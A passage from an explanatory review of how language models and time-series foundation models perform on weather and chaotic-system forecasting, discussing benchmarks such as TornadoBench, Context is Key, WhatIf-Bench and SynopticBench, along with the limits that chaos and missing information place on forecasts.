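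The language models' most common mistake was to forecast too much risk. On the 22 days without any true risk, o3 drew a risk area every time, while the human forecasters did so on 11. Under the published formula, even one tornado creates an area of 5% risk, yet Chen lists five tornado reports on those 22 days. The published method may leave out a step, or a few of o3's false alarms may have been partly justified, though five reports could explain at most five of the 22.

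An empty map every day would score 100% on the 22 days without risk. Those days have a combined weight of 22 out of 204, so the TornadoBench score would be at least 10.8%, higher than that of any language model in the test. The human forecasters' maps scored clearly higher than empty maps would. Empty maps would still be useless as forecasts, since they would miss three outbreak days with 305 tornado reports between them.

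The three outbreak days have 44% of the total weight, so the ranking depends heavily on a few storms. On one of those days, 14 March, the best language model nearly matched the human forecasters, scoring 9.45% against their 9.51%. Chen chose this day as an example because it had the smallest gap between the two scores.

GPT-5's score fell as its reasoning setting increased, from 8.51% at minimal to 7.23%, 6.28% and 3.54% at low, medium and high. The number of days with a valid map also fell, from 39 to 36, 31 and 30, because the model more often failed to produce a map file in the required format. The published false-alarm rates fit a calculation that leaves out the failed days. If the main score also leaves them out, each setting was scored on a different set of days, and losing a single outbreak day could change the result considerably.

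The models also made little use of the soundings. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning requested about one every eight days, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about five a day, out of the 50 allowed. Human forecasters routinely examine such profiles and can also consult other weather models and recent observations. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in the information available rather than in how well each forecaster interpreted it. A statistical model that converts HRRR output directly into tornado probabilities would help separate these causes, but the comparison does not include one.

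All the language models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. AgentCaster can run on each day's new HRRR output, so it could test current models on days after their training data ends.

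## Why physical processes are hard to forecast from past values

In most of the tests on rain, rivers and temperature, the language models received a list of past values from one place, or no measurements at all. Three common explanations for their weak forecasts are that the list lacks information the forecast needs, that the process is chaotic, and that the model lacks the equations of physics. Which explanation is right matters because a better language model might learn the equations but could not recover information missing from its input.

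### What one station's record leaves out

Suppose a weather station recorded highs of 17, 18, 21, 23 and 24 °C on five consecutive days in two different years. In one year, a cold front lay 800 km to the west on the fifth day, and the next day's high was 16 °C. In the other year, high pressure covered the whole region, and the next day's high was 26 °C. A model that receives only the five highs has to make the same forecast both times. The point forecast with the lowest RMSE is 21 °C, which is wrong by 5 °C in each year.

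Sometimes a longer record makes up for missing measurements. For example, two photographs of a swinging pendulum taken in quick succession show which way it is moving, which a single photograph cannot. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a similar result for many systems that follow fixed rules without randomness. The states of such a system often settle onto a limited set, called an attractor. If the attractor has dimension d, 2d + 1 successive values of almost any single quantity are enough to identify the system's complete state.

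The standard example is the Lorenz system, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a highly simplified model of rising and sinking air. It has three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

A single value of x is not enough to determine y or z. But Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* that, because the system has only three dimensions, at most seven successive values of x are needed to predict the next one. The theorem guarantees only that a formula for the next value exists. A forecaster still has to learn it from data, and measurement errors make this harder.

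*Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2024) measured how much missing variables worsen forecasts of 135 chaotic systems, including the Lorenz system, with three to six variables each. Zhang and Gilpin trained several networks to forecast each variable from 512 of its own past values, and then gave the networks all the variables together. With all the variables, errors were lower and forecasts stayed accurate for longer across all the systems. Missing variables therefore made forecasting harder even in small systems where past values could in principle replace them.

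These were networks trained separately for each system, not language models. Similarly, data from an upstream gauge improved the forecasts in the Delaware River test.

### Forecasting by copying

Zhang and Gilpin also tested Chronos, the time-series foundation model, on the same systems. They noticed that it often found an earlier stretch of the input that resembled the latest values and copied what came next. Its forecasts were more accurate when the last 30 values closely matched an earlier part of the series.

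Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned this habit into a forecasting method of its own:

1. Take the last few values of the series, for example five.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of the same length.
3. Choose the stretch with the smallest distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.
4. Copy the values that followed it, and repeat them if the forecast needs more.

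If the station had recorded highs of 17, 18, 20, 23 and 24 °C in some earlier May, their distance from the latest five highs would be 1 °C. If the next three highs that year were 25, 26 and 19 °C, those would become the new forecast.

On the 135 chaotic systems, with 512 past values as input, copying had lower errors than Chronos, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai-2.0 and DynaMix, a foundation model trained on chaotic systems. It needed about a millionth of Chronos's computation. Chronos was better when the input was short, perhaps because it can continue a local trend. Zhang and Gilpin then tried four other kinds of data. The table gives the MAE over 50 steps.

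| Data | Copying | Chronos | TimesFM-2.0 | Time-MoE | Moirai-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow (simulated) | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.382 |
| Heartbeats (electrocardiograms) | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.723 | 0.799 | 0.684 |
| Coupled electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| Coupled oscillators (simulated) | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.624 | 0.070 | 0.004 |

Copying was best or tied for best on three of the four. On turbulent flow, the closest of the four to weather, two foundation models were better, but the difference was small compared with the variation between cases.

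Zhang and Gilpin write that a foundation model that cannot beat copying has arguably not learned the physics of the system. They recommend copying as a baseline, not as a replacement for the models. This baseline would also be useful in tests of language models, since a model that only finds and repeats an earlier pattern can appear to have discovered a rule.

Chronos also used its input in ways other than copying. In the 2024 study, Zhang and Gilpin shuffled short blocks of the input but left the last few values in place. With long inputs, Chronos still forecast better than it did from those last values alone. The shuffled blocks contain little information about the order of events over longer periods, but they show which values are common and which tend to follow each other. For a weather station, this information would partly be a kind of climatology.

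### Why the atmosphere has too many dimensions

Copying works only if the past contains a close match to the most recent values. Zhang and Gilpin show that the average distance to the best match and the error of the next forecast value both shrink in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the record and d is the dimension of the attractor. Across many chaotic systems, the rate they measured had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the predicted rate.

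To halve the error, the record therefore has to be 2^d times as long, where d is the dimension of the attractor. This is 4 times as long for two dimensions, about 1,000 times for ten and about 10¹⁵ times for fifty. Nobody can collect enough data to forecast a system with fifty independent dimensions this way.

Weather records are too short to contain close matches for the state of the whole atmosphere. Lorenz once searched five years of twice-daily weather patterns for close matches and found many mediocre ones but no good ones. Meteorologists later estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two patterns that match within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. Good matches are realistic only for a small area, or when two or three numbers summarise the whole pattern.

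The record of a single station covers a very small area, so it contains many matches, but they match only at the station. In the two years with identical highs, the weather to the west was different, and so was the next day's temperature.

Real thermometers are far too imprecise for past readings from one station to reveal the state of the rest of the atmosphere. In theory, a long enough sequence of perfect readings could do so if the atmosphere followed fixed rules exactly. But a front 800 km away may change today's temperature at the station only slightly, by far less than the error of the reading. Weather models avoid this problem by starting from measurements taken where the front is.

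### How chaos limits a forecast

In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. An initial error e(0) becomes e(t) = e(0)·exp(λt) after time t, where λ is the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. The time 1/λ, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7, is called the Lyapunov time.

For the Lorenz system, λ is about 0.906, so the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 time units. If a prompt gives the values rounded to two decimals, the initial error is up to 0.005. Since x mostly stays between −20 and 20, an error of 10 makes a forecast useless. An initial error of 0.005 reaches that size after ln(10/0.005)/0.906 ≈ 8.4 time units.

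A third decimal would extend the useful forecast by ln(10)/0.906, or about 2.5 time units, as would each further decimal. Using six decimals instead of two makes the input 10,000 times as precise, but the forecast is useful for only a little more than twice as long. This is why rounding matters more in a chaotic system than in an ordinary seasonal series. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the equations and all three variables, so a forecaster who must work out y and z from rounded values of x would do worse.

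Real models fall far short of this limit. Zhang and Gilpin counted a forecast as valid until its error exceeded 30%. The best versions of Chronos reached about one Lyapunov time, whereas a forecast of the Lorenz system made with its equations and two-decimal inputs could stay valid for roughly six. One Chronos forecast of the Lorenz system stayed close to the true values for more than three Lyapunov times, but forecasts from other starting points were much worse.

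Even one Lyapunov time was a good result for so little data. The three largest versions of Chronos beat every network that Zhang and Gilpin trained on the same 512 values, except N-BEATS. As far as the researchers know, Chronos's training data included no trajectories from these systems. Other work has shown that some of the networks Chronos beat can forecast further ahead with much more training data.

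Chaos also limits physics-based models and AI weather models, so it cannot by itself explain why a language model is less accurate than they are on day 5. It does make missing information more harmful. In the Lorenz system, a forecaster whose initial error is 100 times as large as another's has a useful forecast that is shorter by ln(100)/0.906, or 5.1 time units, even if both know the equations perfectly. The atmosphere has no single error growth rate λ, because errors in individual thunderclouds grow much faster than errors in large weather patterns. But larger initial errors still shorten the useful forecast, which is one reason weather services put so much effort into estimating the initial state.

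Some properties of a chaotic system remain predictable after forecasts of its individual values fail. Chronos's forecasts often still had about the right range and shape long after they had diverged from the actual path. Meteorologists make a similar distinction between weather and climate. In May, a forecaster can say how often August days are hot, but not which days will be hot.

### Llama 2 on simple systems

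The best evidence that a language model can learn the behaviour of a physical system from numbers alone comes from Liu and colleagues. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 up to about 1,000 values from systems with known rules, without describing the systems in the prompt. They then calculated the model's full forecast distribution for the next value from the probabilities it assigned to successive digits, and compared this with the true distribution.

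One of the systems was the logistic map, x(t+1) = 3.9·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), a simple model of population growth that behaves chaotically. One version added a little noise at each step, so the correct forecast was a distribution whose width depended on the current value. Given 979 values, Llama 2 produced a distribution for the next one that was very close to the true distribution in both position and width. With long inputs, the model did at least as well as a small neural network trained on the same series.

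The error fell steadily as the input grew, following a power law in most of the systems, including the Lorenz system, even though the prompt contained only x. The exceptions were two kinds of random walk, where the error stopped falling after about 100 values. Liu and colleagues attribute this to random walks continually moving into ranges that the earlier values do not cover. The model also had difficulty with random sequences of symbols in which each symbol depends on the one before. With nine or more different symbols, longer inputs hardly helped.

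Memorisation is a very unlikely explanation, because the researchers generated the series themselves. The results therefore contradict any general claim that a model trained on text cannot predict physical systems. The task was still much simpler than weather forecasting. Llama 2 predicted only one step at a time, always from the true earlier values, so its errors could not grow from step to step. The systems also had at most three variables and fixed rules.

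It is also unclear whether the model learned the "governing principles" in the paper's title. The researchers rescaled each series to lie between 1.50 and 8.50 with two decimals, which leaves only 701 possible values. By the 980th value of the logistic map, most of these values or their close neighbours have already occurred. A model could make a good forecast by looking up what followed them, without representing the formula. With noise, the spread of those earlier outcomes would also give roughly the right width for the forecast distribution.

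Zhang and Gilpin show that copying produces the same kind of power law. They connect copying to induction heads, small circuits inside language models that complete a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text now reaches "A", the circuit makes "B" more likely to be predicted next. Such circuits form during training on text and could work on digits too. This would explain why a text model can forecast numbers at all, but Zhang and Gilpin did not examine Llama 2's internals to check.

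Liu and colleagues show that the model does more than repeat the last value when forecasting the Lorenz system. But they do not compare it with any other forecaster on this system, such as one that extends the curve smoothly from the last few points, which could be very accurate over one short time step.

Whether language models' skill with sequences carries over to numerical series is contested, according to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which cites experiments in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model.

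### The Common Task Framework

*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tests many methods on two chaotic systems, the Lorenz system and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The latter is u_t + u·u_x + u_xx + μ·u_xxxx = 0, where the subscripts stand for derivatives in time and space. It describes a quantity u that varies along a line, represented here by 1,024 points. It is somewhat more like weather than the Lorenz system is, because what happens at one point depends on its neighbours.

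Each method gets twelve scores for each system. They cover short forecasts, the statistics of long forecasts, removing noise, forecasting from noisy data, forecasting from only 100 time steps (the other tasks usually provide 10,000 to learn from), and forecasting with a parameter value absent from the training data. Scores range from −100 to 100, with 100 for a perfect result. On short forecasts, predicting zero everywhere scores 0.

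The table gives each forecasting system's average over the twelve scores and its score for short forecasts of the Lorenz system from clean data. The last six rows are pretrained models that Wyder and colleagues used without further training.

| Method | Lorenz, average | Lorenz, short forecast | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 64.5 | 99.3 | 15.6 |
| Reservoir computer | 54.9 | 99.9 | 18.9 |
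| SINDy | 19.2 | 81.8 | −3.0 |
| Always the average | −4.7 | 51.7 | −3.0 |
| Physics-informed network | −8.5 | 62.8 | Not listed |
| Always zero | −39.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sundial | 45.3 | 53.2 | −0.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | 28.8 | 51.4 | −2.5 |
| Chronos | −7.3 | 34.8 | −23.0 |
| Moirai | −12.1 | 50.0 | −93.8 |
| LLMTime (Llama 7B) | −36.9 | 4.6 | −100 |
| Panda | −59.6 | −69.1 | −96.1 |

A reservoir computer is a large network with fixed random connections, and training adjusts only its output layer. Both the reservoir computer and the LSTM forecast the Lorenz system almost perfectly over short periods, although neither contains the system's equations.

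LLMTime is the only general-purpose language model in the table, and its scores are very poor. All twelve of its Lorenz scores are within nine points of those for predicting zero everywhere, which suggests that most of its output was close to zero, perhaps because the program scaled or read the numbers incorrectly. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation it scored exactly −100 on every task, which is also the score for a method that produces no result. Wyder and colleagues do not say whether LLMTime made very bad forecasts or produced none.

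LLMTime also had much less information than the trained methods. It received 200 tokens of one variable at a time, which is about 50 values if each takes three digits and a comma. It also used a small language model from 2023. Panda, which was trained specifically on chaotic systems, still did worse on the Lorenz system than predicting zero everywhere. The pretrained models' scores may therefore reflect how the researchers ran them as much as their ability.

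The trained methods scored much worse with less data. With only 100 steps to learn from, the LSTM's score for short Lorenz forecasts fell from 99.3 to 66.6, barely above the 66.0 from always predicting the average. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the LSTM's score fell from 95.2 to 7.3, and the reservoir computer's fell from almost 100 to −12.4. The networks could learn chaotic motion without equations, but they needed a long record of all the variables.

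### Whether the missing equations are the problem

Wang and Karimi attribute GPT-4o's weak rainfall forecasts partly to the lack of physical constraints such as the conservation of energy. They argue that the model learned patterns in text and so cannot take causes into account as a physical model does. They did not test this explanation. None of their four conditions gave GPT-4o an equation, a constraint or the state of the atmosphere.

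AI weather models are strong evidence against the general form of the argument. GraphCast and AIFS contain no explicit equations of motion or heat, yet they are more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model on most measures. Unlike GPT-4o, they take the state of the whole atmosphere as input and were trained on decades of such states.

Physics still contributes to these models' success because a physics-based model helped produce their training data, which therefore largely obey the equations. A network can learn from these data that air flows around low pressure without being given the rule. The evidence shows that a forecaster with enough good data does not need built-in equations, though they may still be useful when data are scarce.

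The Common Task Framework offers a small test of that second case. Wyder and colleagues gave a physics-informed network the form of the Lorenz equations and had it estimate the coefficients. Training penalises such a network for both errors on the data and violations of the equations. Its average score was still slightly below that of always predicting the mean, and with 100 steps of clean data its short forecasts scored only 23.6. SINDy, which builds equations from a list of possible terms, did better on short forecasts but was far behind the LSTM overall.

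This result is weak evidence against using equations to forecast, because researchers designed physics-informed networks mainly to fill in a solution between known points, not to continue it into the future. A numerical solver with the correct equations and an accurate starting state would forecast the Lorenz system very well for several Lyapunov times. The result shows that adding equations to a network does not automatically make it a good forecaster.

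Equations should help most in conditions that the training data do not cover, such as the record-breaking weather on which a physics-based model outperformed three AI weather models. The Common Task Framework includes a comparable task, forecasting a system whose parameter lies outside the range of the training examples. The reservoir computer scored almost 100 on this task for the Lorenz system, which has three variables, but only 40 for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which has a thousand. The LSTM scored 60 for Lorenz, no better than always predicting the average, and −40 for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, which was worse than predicting the average. Some networks can thus handle new conditions in a small system without equations, but this becomes much harder in a system with many variables.

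## What language models add when given text, tools or another model's forecast

A language model can take in text, other measurements and another model's forecast, which contain some of the information missing from a list of past values. It does not always use them well. GPT-4o flattened the peaks in a rain forecast that researchers supplied, and Murphy's system bypassed its language model for temperature questions. But language models get their best results in tests that provide more than past values.

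### Text that changes the forecast

In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built 71 forecasting tasks whose answers depend on more than past values. Most use real data on subjects such as solar power, road traffic, electricity use and fire-brigade call-outs, and the researchers wrote the accompanying text by hand.

In one task, a cash machine has almost no withdrawals every other week. According to the text, this was due to maintenance, and there will be none in future, so a forecaster who continues the pattern will be wrong. In another task, the forecaster must predict the speed of a fan in a wind tunnel. The text states that the fan turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute at full load and that its speed is roughly proportional to the load, and it lists the coming load settings. A setting of 0.2 therefore means about 600 revolutions per minute, whatever the recent speeds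 were.

Each forecaster produces 25 possible futures per case. The score extends the CRPS:

score = α · [½ · (average CRPS inside the region of interest) + ½ · (average CRPS outside it) + 10 · (penalty for breaking a stated limit)].

The region of interest is the set of time steps that the text is mainly about, and α puts tasks with different units on a common scale. Lower scores are better.

In one task about electricity use, for example, the text describes a heatwave that starts at 18:00, lasts about three hours and raises a city's consumption to about five times the usual level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consumption is normally 100 kW every hour and the forecast covers 24 hours. For a single-valued forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error.

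| Forecast | Average error in the 3 heatwave hours (kW) | Average error in the other 21 hours (kW) | Score before scaling by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW throughout | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| 300 kW in the heatwave hours | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 kW for three hours, but one hour late | 133 | 19 | 76 |
| 500 kW in the heatwave hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three heatwave hours are an eighth of the day but get half the weight. A forecaster therefore gets credit for using the text even if its timing is slightly off, unlike with the ordinary error scores, which penalized the late storm in the ten-day rain example.

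The researchers added this surge to the record, so no method could have predicted it from past values. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can use a sentence to forecast the right numbers, but not how often such a useful sentence exists.

### Results with and without the text

The table shows average scores for some of the forecasters. "Direct" means that the language model wrote the whole forecast in one reply.

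| Forecaster | With text | Past values only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, direct | 0.159 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3 70B, LLM Processes | 0.236 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.274 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, direct | 0.463 | 0.305 |
| Time-LLM | 0.476 | 0.458 |
| Chronos-Large | Cannot use text | 0.326 |
| ARIMA | Cannot use text | 0.475 |
| Moirai-Large | Cannot use text | 0.520 |

The text lowered the error of Llama 3.1 405B by two thirds, to about half that of Chronos. Without the text, the model only matched ARIMA and did much worse than Chronos, so its advantage came from using the text and not from continuing numbers better. Time-LLM, the network built around a frozen language model, gained nothing from the text, and the very small Qwen model did worse with it.

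GPT-4o had the best average rank in the main comparison, but a few very inaccurate forecasts worsened its average score. Williams and colleagues count a forecast as a significant failure if it misses by at least five times the range of the true values, and they cap its score at 5. One of GPT-4o's failures was on a task whose text contained numbers in scientific notation. Anyone using such forecasts automatically would need a check for implausible values.

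All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may fail less often. The tasks also differ from the weather forecasts discussed so far. Twelve of the 71 concern climate data, but they involve forecasting sunshine or solar power rather than rain, temperature or river flow.

### Known changes in outside variables

Additional information can also be numerical. *WhatIf-Bench*, from October 2026, tests whether a forecaster can learn how outside variables affect a series and then predict how the series will respond to a planned change. Its 100 series come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The researchers set the effects of the outside variables, so they know the correct response exactly.

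In an invented example, a water network's record shows demand rising twice, to 1.2 and 1.5 times its normal level, and pressure falling both times. A "Replay" task sets future demand to 1.5 times normal again, while a "Novel" task sets it to 2 times normal, a level not in the record. Varying the number of variables, the number of past events and the length of the history gives 37,665 tasks.

The table shows skill relative to persistence. The overall scores match a geometric average of the errors on the two kinds of task, so we can calculate the Novel score of t0-gamma, the best foundation model in the test.

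| Forecaster | Overall | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| t0-gamma (foundation model) | 64.5% | 77.3% | About 44% |
| TimesFM-3 (foundation model) | 61.6% | About 75% | About 42% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

The two language models had the highest overall skill, ahead of every tested foundation model that accepts outside variables. They gave only one value per step, which is a disadvantage under the probabilistic score in the table. When the researchers scored all forecasters on single values, Claude's lead over t0-gamma grew from 8 to 14 points.

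This result contrasts with the one from GIFT-Eval-CTX, where Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than repeating the last seasonal cycle when given only unnamed numbers. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the baseline here was repeating the last value, which is easier to beat. But the comparison with foundation models also reversed between the two tests, which suggests that language models are much better at inferring a relationship between variables than at continuing a single series.

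Their lead was much smaller on Novel tasks, where Gemini was about level with the two best foundation models. With one outside variable, both language models had a skill of 75% on these tasks. With five, Claude's skill fell to 19% and Gemini's to 15%, while t0-gamma's was 27%. More past events raised Claude's skill from 24% to 58%.

XGBoost collapsed because decision trees give the same answer for any value beyond the largest one in their training data, so they cannot predict a stronger response. The two regressions in the table were also weak baselines, because they used only the outside variables at each step and not the series' own recent values.

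The test provides the future values of the outside variables, which is the main difficulty for natural processes. An operator can choose a pump setting, but a river forecaster has to rely on predicted rain. The language models were also slow. Claude took about 270 seconds per series, compared with about 0.4 seconds for TimesFM-3 and about 0.04 seconds for t0-gamma.

### Training curves

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and nine other language models with specialised forecasters, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. The series recorded AI training runs rather than a physical process. Some tracked a network's error, or loss, which usually falls smoothly, and others tracked its reward in reinforcement learning, which is much noisier. Each forecaster received the first fifth of a run and predicted the rest. The language models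 also received the run's settings, description and code.

On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66 relative to persistence, and Claude Opus 5 had 0.65. LC-PFN, a small network designed for learning curves, had 0.62 without any text. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 scored much lower. On one of the two groups of loss curves, neither exceeded 0.46, while Claude had 0.70. On reward curves, Claude had 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method had 0.13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, also a strong language model, had −0.15.

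Part of Claude's advantage on reward curves came from text. Without the description and code, its skill was 0.33. In a cleaner test of what text adds, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the visible part of the curve. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead when the visible part ended was right in 46% of pairs.

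Adding the full curves of three similar past runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. But it had no advantage over FT-PFN, a specialised network, when both were given the same three runs. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a skill of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for FT-PFN. Letting the language models run code and search the literature changed their skill by at most 0.11.

These results do not transfer easily to weather, because a written description of a weather station does not determine its temperatures the way a training run's settings largely determine its loss curve. The models were also probably trained on a great deal of text about how such settings work.

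### Choosing among another model's forecasts

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, combine a language model with a time-series foundation model so that the language model never writes a forecast value:

1. The foundation model proposes eight continuations for the next part of the forecast period.
2. The language model decides whether the text matters for that part. If it does, the model ranks the eight.
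3. The foundation model extends a chosen continuation to the end of the period.
4. The language model gives the complete forecast a mark from 0 to 9 for how well it fits the text.
5. The program repeats this 64 times, returning more often to beginnings that led to high marks, and draws the final forecasts mainly from those.

The researchers tested the method on the *Context is Key* tasks with small language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the scores with Qwen 2.5 7B, where lower is better.

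| Version | With Chronos | With TimesFM |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model alone, without text | 0.274 | 0.254 |
| Language model picks the best 25 of 64 complete forecasts | 0.277 | 0.256 |
| Full method | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Full method without the ranking in step 2 | 0.284 | 0.260 |

The full method lowered the error by 5% with Chronos and 4% with TimesFM. The second row is an important control, because it uses the same 64 marks but no step-by-step search, and it did not improve on the foundation model at all. Without the ranking, the method did worse than the foundation model alone. The gains were small but consistent across four language models. (Chronos scored 0.326 in the original study, so scores from the two studies should not be mixed.)

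The same Qwen model scored 0.220 when it reasoned step by step and wrote the forecast itself, better than any version of the combined method. The heatwave task suggests that this is because the combined method can only choose from what Chronos proposes, and Chronos is very unlikely to propose a fivefold surge that the past values do not contain. But direct forecasting was much less reliable. The other three language models scored between 0.322 and 0.593 with the same prompt. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed sentences from unrelated tasks into the text, the errors of direct forecasts rose by 20% to 29%, while those of the combined method rose by about 2%.

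The study also reports error reductions of up to 60% on Time-MMD, a benchmark that pairs series with written reports. The baseline was one random forecast from Chronos, while the combined method returned one near the middle of its 64 forecasts. A central forecast usually has a lower squared error than a random one, so much of the gain may come from this choice rather than from the text. A central forecast chosen without the text would be a better baseline.

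### Keeping the weather forecast fixed

Weather services could also use language models for tasks other than numerical forecasting, such as drafting warnings or answering questions about data. Xu and colleagues ask when a language component improves a forecast enough to justify adding it. They point out that weather already has strong specialist models, and that an error score alone cannot reflect the different harms caused by a delayed warning and a badly calibrated probability.

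A test of whether a language model helps forecasters has to give every team the same numerical forecast. If one team receives both a language model and a better weather model, and its flood warnings go out 20 minutes earlier than another team's, either model could be the cause. If both teams use the same weather model, the language model is the more likely cause, and the improvement is in workflow rather than in predicting the atmosphere.

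*Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a language model answers weather questions by writing and running code. The model can look up past weather in ERA5, find places on a map, calculate climatology, run a simplified climate simulator and produce forecasts with Stormer, an AI weather model. The paper's benchmark has 2,230 questions, from simple lookups to forecasts and written reports.

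With these tools, GPT-5-Mini answered 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 17% without tools or data. Across five language models, the tools raised the share of correct answers by 28 to 44 percentage points. The systems answered 76% to 91% of the easy questions correctly, but only 14% to 38% of the hard ones. Most of the easy questions involve finding or calculating something in the data. GPT-5.2 wrote the best weather reports, which scored only 0.27 out of 1. All the models failed completely at global climate outlooks for the next three months.

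This is good evidence that a language model can operate weather software for someone who cannot write code. Stormer makes the forecasts, so the result does not show that the language model can forecast weather. The model without tools also had no weather data, so most of the gain may come from access to the data. Comparing the system with a meteorologist who uses the same data and Stormer forecasts would show how much work the system saves and how many errors it adds.

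### Writing forecast discussions

Two benchmarks test whether language models can turn an existing forecast into the kind of forecast discussion that US weather offices write. Both give every model the same forecast, so their scores measure how well the models write.

Singh and colleagues collected 7,732 discussions written by 13 offices between January and April 2026 and paired each with one WeatherNext 2 forecast. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, rewarding it for staying close to the supplied forecast and for using the profession's format and vocabulary. On two offices left out of training, its style score rose from 0.318 to 0.619, and its score for using the supplied data rose from 0.881 to 0.940.

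Both measures are easy to satisfy, and no meteorologist judged the texts. The style score uses a short list of words, such as "trough" and "advection", and counts how many of those in the human text also appear in the model's text. The training rewarded such words directly. A text gets full marks for temperature if any number in it is within 3 °F of the forecast value. Only about 14% of the numbers in the human discussions appeared in the model's versions, both before and after training. The researchers attribute this to the input, which covered one moment, while a human discussion covers several days.

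*SynopticBench* (Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal, 2026) uses a much larger collection, about 1.37 million discussions from 2016 to 2025. The models receive maps from the GFS, the main US physics-based global model. The score measures whether the generated text puts high and low pressure in the right places. Suppose the generated text has a trough over Colorado and a ridge over Texas, while the human text has a trough over the Rockies and low pressure over Iowa. The two troughs match because both are low pressure in related places, so two of the four systems match and the score is 0.5.

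The most informative baseline is a text version of climatology, an old discussion that the researchers picked at random from the same office and month. The table shows scores for single discussions and for all 117 offices combined.

| Source of the text | Single discussions | All offices together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.201 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the discussions | 0.263 | 0.629 |
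| Old discussion, same office and month | 0.201 | 0.681 |
| Discussion for the most similar past map | 0.157 | 0.619 |

Gemini's texts scored no better than old discussions written about different weather. The small trained model did better than the old texts on single discussions but worse across all offices combined, where the old texts had the highest score of any method tested. Either the models read the maps poorly, or texts can score well by using phrases that are usually true of a region. An earlier Gemini model, used as a judge, rated Gemini's texts above the old ones, by 0.42 to 0.24, but it may be biased towards writing similar to its own.

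### Forecasters' text and hurricane winds

*Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (Azizi, Tam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using the US National Hurricane Center's forecast discussions as input helps to predict changes in a tropical cyclone's wind speed. The study used 637 storms from 2002 to 2023 and kept the last two seasons for testing.

The researchers' main network uses RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to turn each discussion into a vector, and combines this with 13 measurements of the storm and its surroundings. With the same measurements, adding the text lowered the average error in wind speed 24 hours ahead from 9.89 to 8.90 knots, or 10%. The improvement remained statistically significant when the researchers resampled whole storms to account for the dependence between forecasts for the same storm. With XGBoost and a different text model,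 the error fell by only 4%, from 9.88 to 9.49 knots. Persistence had an error of 13.78 knots.

The useful information in this test came from human experts, who had seen satellite images and the output of physics-based models and summarised both in the discussion. Azizi and colleagues removed the table of official wind forecasts, but the remaining prose may still contain forecast values. The discussions also came out at least three hours after the measurements, so some of the gain may reflect newer observations. The researchers therefore warn against treating the result as an improvement in operational forecasting. To help a forecaster on duty, the model would have to beat the official wind forecast that the Center publishes with the same discussion.
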